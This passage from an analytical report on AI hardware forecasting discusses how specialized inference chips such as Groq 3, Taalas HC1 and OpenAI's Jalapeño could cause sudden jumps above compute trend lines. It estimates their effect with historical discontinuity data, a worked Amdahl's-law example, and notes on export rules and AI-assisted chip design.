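One remedy is to model each type of chip separately instead of fitting a single line. The forecaster would identify what currently limits each design, track efforts to remove that obstacle, and estimate how much performance would rise if they succeeded. The obstacles differ widely. Cerebras's performance depends partly on how many wafer-sized chips its manufacturer, TSMC, can wire together. Groq is limited by the cost and bulk of on-chip memory and by the number of chips a large model needs. GPUs lose the most performance to idle circuits and to the different demands of training and inference.

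Such a model would also have to allow for faster chip design. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2026 that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Google's Jeff Dean expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. If he is right, design costs would fall and more kinds of specialized chips would be worth making. This kind of model is still a proposal, and nobody seems to have published a complete forecast based on one.

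Epoch has instead kept a single measure and improved it. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, a little above the 2.25-fold growth in *AI 2027*. An estimate of agent capacity based on growth in peak computing power would therefore have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year. The gap came largely from newer chips, and Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

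Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses another alternative to peak speed, estimating how much text the world's chips could produce if they all ran one open model, Kimi K2.6. It concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents that work with long documents. The estimate is closer to what users need than peak speed is, but it depends on the model chosen.

### Why the old trends may still work

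Forecasters have two good reasons not to abandon the trend lines yet. First, GPUs will probably remain the dominant AI chips until about 2028, which is as far as the AI Futures Project's power projection goes. Second, Groq and Cerebras could double their output several times without noticeably changing the world's total AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of that total and that Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest.

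The trends also already include a good deal of specialization. Counts of total computing power include TPUs, which Google makes with Broadcom's help. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You found that the TPU computing power Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Jumps in chip performance look smaller in industry-wide figures because buyers adopt new technology gradually. According to Epoch AI, new number formats took three to four years to spread. An eightfold gain from 16-bit tensor cores, spread over four years, adds about 70% a year to the trend, so it looks like ordinary progress.

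But a trend that includes past specialization continues only if designers keep finding similar gains. Narrower numbers cannot provide them for long, because Nvidia's chips have already gone from 32 bits to 4, which is three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. A forecaster who extends the growth in raw operations per second is therefore assuming that something else will replace narrower numbers as a source of gains. Faster memory might do so for inference, as Epoch's new index suggests, but its gains would not show up in a count of operations.

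### Export rules

Governments use the same measures to decide which chips companies may sell abroad. Under the 2026 US rules, a chip qualifies for more lenient treatment if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is its 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second multiplied by 8.

The limit on DRAM bandwidth does not work for chips without DRAM. Nvidia's figures for the LPX rack imply that each Groq 3 chip does about 1,230 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of roughly 9,800. The chip would be below both limits, yet it reads its on-chip memory at 23 times the permitted DRAM speed. Other provisions may still cover it, and a buyer would need dozens of these chips to run a medium-sized model. But regulators who count only TPP and DRAM bandwidth would miss the fast on-chip memory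 that makes the chip useful.

Limits on a country's total computing power have the same weakness. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government dropped in 2025, would have set national quotas in total TPP. A country that used its quota on chips designed for fast inference could have run far more AI agents than the quota implied.

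## Allowing for a sudden hardware jump in an AI forecast

A forecaster can keep the trend line and still allow for a chip that outperforms it by estimating three more numbers: the chance that such a chip arrives in time, how much better it would be than other hardware at that point, and the share of the work it could do. The cryptographers who set key lengths after DES could skip the first number because they planned for the strongest attacker. An AI forecaster needs all three, and the methods for estimating them are rough.

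### How often trends jump

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, each brought more than a century of progress at once. On average, a trend had 0.001 jumps of this size per year, or a 0.5% chance of one in any five years.

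AI Impacts (2015) lists 88 jumps in the same data, of which only 14 were both larger than a century of progress at the earlier rate and clearly outside the earlier trend. Counting all 88 raises the chance of a jump within five years to about 3%. The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. But most of the jumps came after 1800 and some of the records go back much further, so the modern rate may be higher than the average.

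Measuring jumps in years also makes these figures hard to apply to chips. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, ten years of progress is a 27-fold gain and a century is about a 200-trillion-fold gain. A chip ten times better than its rivals would be only seven years ahead, which is too small a jump for AI Impacts to count. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to jumps of the size AI chips might deliver.

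The study is more useful for judging which measures are likely to jump. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked a product's overall performance had a jump of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT, but Grace found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper explosive. The speed at which one user receives text is a single feature, while the cost of producing all the text is closer to overall performance. Jumps should therefore be rarer in cost than in speed, and the chips built for language models have so far followed that pattern.

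Jumps also tended to come with a change in the growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Bitcoin mining fits the pattern, with chips improving another 77-fold in the three and a half years after the first mining chips went on sale.

### The best chip anyone could build

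A forecaster can put a limit on the size of the jump by looking at the most specialized chip available. For language models, that is Taalas's HC1, which has a single model built into its circuits. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts it at about 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs. That gain equals nearly 12 years of progress at one doubling every 2.1 years.

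Other calculations allow only a much smaller jump. Dally and colleagues found that a dedicated chip could save at most 23% on the V100's matrix arithmetic, a gain of only 1.3-fold. That limit leaves out data movement, which is where the HC1 gets its lead.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a better guide to what a large company might build. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June and describes it as an inference chip for all language models, designed with the chip company Broadcom. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, found that it produced about as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's Rubin, and more per watt. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although the analysts watched the tests in its laboratory. The tests also used fairly simple requests.

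Jalapeño's lead could grow, because the Rubin systems used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Shan and colleagues say this technique cuts the cost of a token three- to fivefold. If it worked as well on Jalapeño, Rubin would cost three to five times as much to run. That lead would still be much smaller than the HC1's 48-fold lead, and Nvidia's software will improve too.

Estimated ceilings on chip performance can also be wrong. Mining chips passed Fuchs and Wentzlaff's preferred limit by a factor of 4.6 within seven years. Even a correct ceiling doesn't show when a sudden jump will happen, so forecasters can't get the probability of a jump from it.

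### A trend for each kind of chip

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, but rockets could not yet fly far enough to compete. Grace argues that anyone who plotted the two trends separately could have predicted that a jump would come when rockets gained the range.

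The same approach works for AI chips if the forecaster then averages the lines by how much buyers spend on each chip. If a new chip does J times as much per dollar as the rest and takes a share w of spending, the average rises by a factor of

1 + w × (J − 1).

In the last quarter of 2025, Google's sixth-generation TPU delivered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But the TPU received only 2.7% of spending, according to Epoch AI, so it raised average performance per dollar by about 4%. A chip with ten times the performance per dollar of everything else would raise the average 1.9-fold if it received a tenth of spending.

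This method needs a performance history for each design, and the designs most likely to jump have almost none. Taalas, for example, has made only one chip so far, the HC1. The method also needs a measure that compares the designs fairly. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives Jalapeño's peak speed as 13.4 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and 3.4 in 8-bit, where Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra reaches 10. A tracker that counts 8-bit operations would rate Blackwell Ultra about three times as high as Jalapeño, even though Jalapeño beat the Blackwell chips it was tested against on tokens per watt.

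### Early signs

Chips take years to design and manufacture, so outsiders often see signs of a new chip before it reaches its first customer. The table lists some of these signs from mining and AI.

| Early sign | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA versions | Bitcoin miners began using FPGA boards in June 2011 | The first mining ASIC reached a customer 19 months later |
| Preorders | Butterfly Labs took orders in June 2012 | A rival delivered 7 months later |
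| A new design team | OpenAI began hiring in mid-2024 | The design went to the factory about 16 months later |
| A licensing deal | Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 | Groq 3 racks were in full production 8 months later |
| Performance claims | Etched said in 2024 that its chip was ten times faster than a GPU | It had apparently reached no customers by mid-2026 |

The date for the Groq racks comes from Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*.

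A sign is evidence of a coming jump only if it appears more often before real jumps than before failures. Preorders are weak evidence. Mujtaba (2026), in *Etched Pulls 400+ Engineers From NVIDIA, TSMC & More*, reports $1 billion of demand for Etched's products, but Butterfly Labs also took plenty of orders and then needed nearly a year to fill them. Hiring a team is weak evidence too, since Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI with less to show for it. Licensing deals and takeovers by GPU makers are probably stronger evidence, because the buyer has seen the technology and could lose billions if it is wrong.

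A lack of advance signs is little evidence against a hardware jump when a company builds chips for its own use, as Google did with its first TPU and its video chip.

For the next two years or so, though, a forecaster can mostly count chips that already exist. OpenAI sent the finished design of its Jalapeño chip to the factory in November 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), the company expects only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned output at the end of 2027, two years after the design was finished. A design that nobody has started is unlikely to change the world's computing power before 2029.

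### A worked example

The following forecast is illustrative. It covers the amount of computing a dollar will buy in five years' time, and it starts from the 2.1-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured up to 2023. Without a jump, the gain is

2^(5/2.1) ≈ 5.2.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that within those five years a company starts selling a chip ten times better per dollar than its rivals, and that this chip can do 90% of the work. By Amdahl's law, the whole job then becomes

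1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

times cheaper, so in that branch the total gain is 5.2 × 5.3, or about 27. The mean of the two branches is 0.7 × 5.2 + 0.3 × 27, or about 12. The median is still 5.2, because the jump probably does not happen.

The 30% is a placeholder that isn't based on any study. It is ten times the chance derived from AI Impacts' data, though those data don't include jumps this small. The table shows how the forecast changes with other values.

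| Chance of the jump | Median gain | Mean gain | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| 60% | 27 | 18.5 | 14.1 |

The mean column gives the expected amount of computing. The geometric mean is more useful if an AI's ability rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing, as chess ratings roughly did. By that measure, a 30% chance of a jump is worth about a year and a half of extra progress. The median barely changes until the chance of a jump passes one half, and then it rises fivefold. Publishing only a median date therefore hides the risk of a jump when its chance is below one half.

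A forecast is clearer if it gives two dates, one with the special chip and one without. A computation that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in seven years on the trend alone. If the special chip were on sale now, it would take two years.

How big the jump looks depends on the trend it is compared with. A 5.3-fold gain equals five years of progress in price, but only about one year of growth in the computation used to train leading language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that growth at fivefold a year. Most of it comes from spending, since training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. A wrong guess about next year's budgets could therefore throw off a forecast of training-run size as much as failing to foresee a new chip.

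### From cheaper computing to more capable AI

Most of the new chips only do inference. Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so Axios concludes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. A jump in inference can make AI more capable, mainly by letting developers run more agents, have models reason for longer, and generate more training data with existing models.

The 90% in the example was high for a whole company. Suppose a third of the budget, a larger share than Anthropic spends on serving customers, became ten times cheaper and the company changed nothing else. Its total costs would fall by a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to less than three months of growth in training computation. Inference for research, such as generating synthetic data and practice answers for reinforcement learning, would add to the gain. A company could also move money towards whatever the new chip does well,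 as Darwin's designers did when they rewrote their algorithm around the alignment step.

Evidence on how much extra inference helps is indirect. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, in September 2024. Since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. The difference suggests that longer reasoning raises scores, but developers also train these models differently, which must account for some of the 8 extra points.

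These rates allow a crude estimate of what a hardware jump is worth. Suppose that fivefold annual growth in training computation explains all 6 points that non-reasoning models gained each year, and that extra inference is worth as much as extra training. Then a 5.3-fold jump is worth about 6 points, or five months at the current pace. The first assumption overstates the effect of computation, since better data and methods also helped. The second could be wrong in either direction.

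Inference is already getting cheaper quickly for other reasons. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a 5.3-fold jump is equivalent to three to nine months of ordinary price cuts.

GPUs can also improve suddenly at running agents. According to Nvidia figures reported by Wccftech, one megawatt of GB300 systems supported 61,400 agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, compared with 2,600 on the older H200. That is a 24-fold gain from an ordinary change of GPU generation. However, a single H200 supported only 1.4 agents, so the model was probably too big for the older system to run well.

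Developers would use the extra capacity. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling roughly every month, and a 5.3-fold jump would cover about ten weeks of that growth. It is much less clear how much more research developers would get done. Five times as many agents would still have to wait for the same experiments and human reviewers, and more of them may work on less promising ideas. In chess, the same increase in speed added less and less playing strength as the machines got faster.

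### What could shrink the jump

Manufacturing is the biggest obstacle. Jalapeño is similar in size to Rubin and uses the same TSMC process and the same kind of stacked memory (HBM4). When factories are full, each wafer used for Jalapeños leaves one fewer for Rubins. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's low cost to Broadcom's profit margin, which is smaller than Nvidia's. The smaller margin saves OpenAI money but doesn't increase the world's supply of chips.

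If limited supply held the tenfold chip to a fifth of spending in year five, the chip would raise the average 2.8-fold. The total gain in that branch would be about 15 instead of 27, and the mean forecast would fall from 12 to 8. Old chips would stay in use because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, as Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI concluded, according to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026.

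Groq's chips and the HC1 avoid part of the shortage because they do not need stacked memory. Etched has instead brought in SK Hynix, which makes stacked memory, as an investor, according to *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026). Electricity is also scarce. OpenAI is limited more by power than by money, so it cares about performance per watt, where Jalapeño leads Rubin.

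The need to rewrite software looks like a weaker objection than it did a few years ago. Programs for Jalapeño's chips run to as many as 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code each. OpenAI had no code for the unusual attention step in the DeepSeek models until it ran the benchmark, when its coding agent, Codex, wrote working code without help from the specialists who normally do this. In less than two weeks, the chip's throughput more than doubled at some speeds. Larger and newer models will be harder, and a company without OpenAI's engineers may progress more slowly.

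Changes in model design remain a serious problem for the most specialized chips. Nexithon Technologies notes that the HC1's owner can add a small set of extra weights, but any larger change requires a new chip. OpenAI, by contrast, decided against separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers because the balance between the two kinds of work had already changed several times, as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and then to agents. It gave up some efficiency for a flexible chip, even though it knew more than anyone else about its own future models.

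A forecaster can also count the same gain twice, for example by adding a jump to a trend that already includes jumps, as Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% a year does. With that rate, the example gives a 7-fold gain without the jump and a 39-fold gain with it, but the trend probably already includes part of the added jump. The older 32-bit rate is safer here because it leaves out most earlier specialization.

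The other way is to compare a future chip with today's hardware. Suppose the tenfold chip arrives in three years but is ten times better than a GPU on sale now. By then the trend will have made GPUs 2.7 times better, so the chip will be only 3.7 times better than the GPUs it competes with. After applying Amdahl's law, the jump is 2.9-fold instead of 5.3-fold. Many startups make this kind of comparison because they can only test against GPUs that already exist.

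### AI-assisted chip design

If AI made chips much quicker and cheaper to design, hardware jumps could become more frequent. The best-known example of AI-assisted chip design is OpenAI's Jalapeño. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to the factory in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. OpenAI's models did some of the design and optimization work. According to All About Circuits, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that how much the models shortened the schedule was "very surprising to us."

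Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, notes that the usual time is one and a half to two years, but also offers another explanation for the speed, that Broadcom could reuse circuits it had already designed. The time also depends on the starting point, since the same work took about 16 months counted from the first hiring. A decade earlier, Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months without such tools, although that was a far simpler chip.

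The measured improvements to the chip itself are modest. OpenAI says AI reduced the area of one type of arithmetic unit by 8% and of the matrix engine by 10%. If the whole chip shrank by a tenth, the original area would hold 11% more circuits, equal to about four months of progress at one doubling every 2.1 years. Since AI improved only some of the blocks, the actual gain is smaller.

Faster design also doesn't shorten the slowest steps or lower the cost of masks. Jalapeño needs about two years to go from finished design to large-scale production, so cutting nine months from the design stage would shorten the whole process by perhaps a quarter.

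Cheaper design could still change which chips are worth making. In the simple break-even calculation, halving the design cost also halves the number of chips a maker must sell, from 32,000 to 16,000 at a tenfold speedup. Companies could then afford to make chips for smaller markets and to replace a chip built for a single model more often. The fast software work on Jalapeño may matter even more, because rewriting programs can cost more than designing the chip.

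There is too little evidence to say how much more frequent jumps will become, but the forecast depends heavily on this. A 30% chance of a jump over five years is about 7% a year. If AI tools doubled the number of serious attempts, and the rate of jumps doubled as a result, the five-year chance would rise to about 51%. The median gain in the example would then rise from 5.2 to 27.
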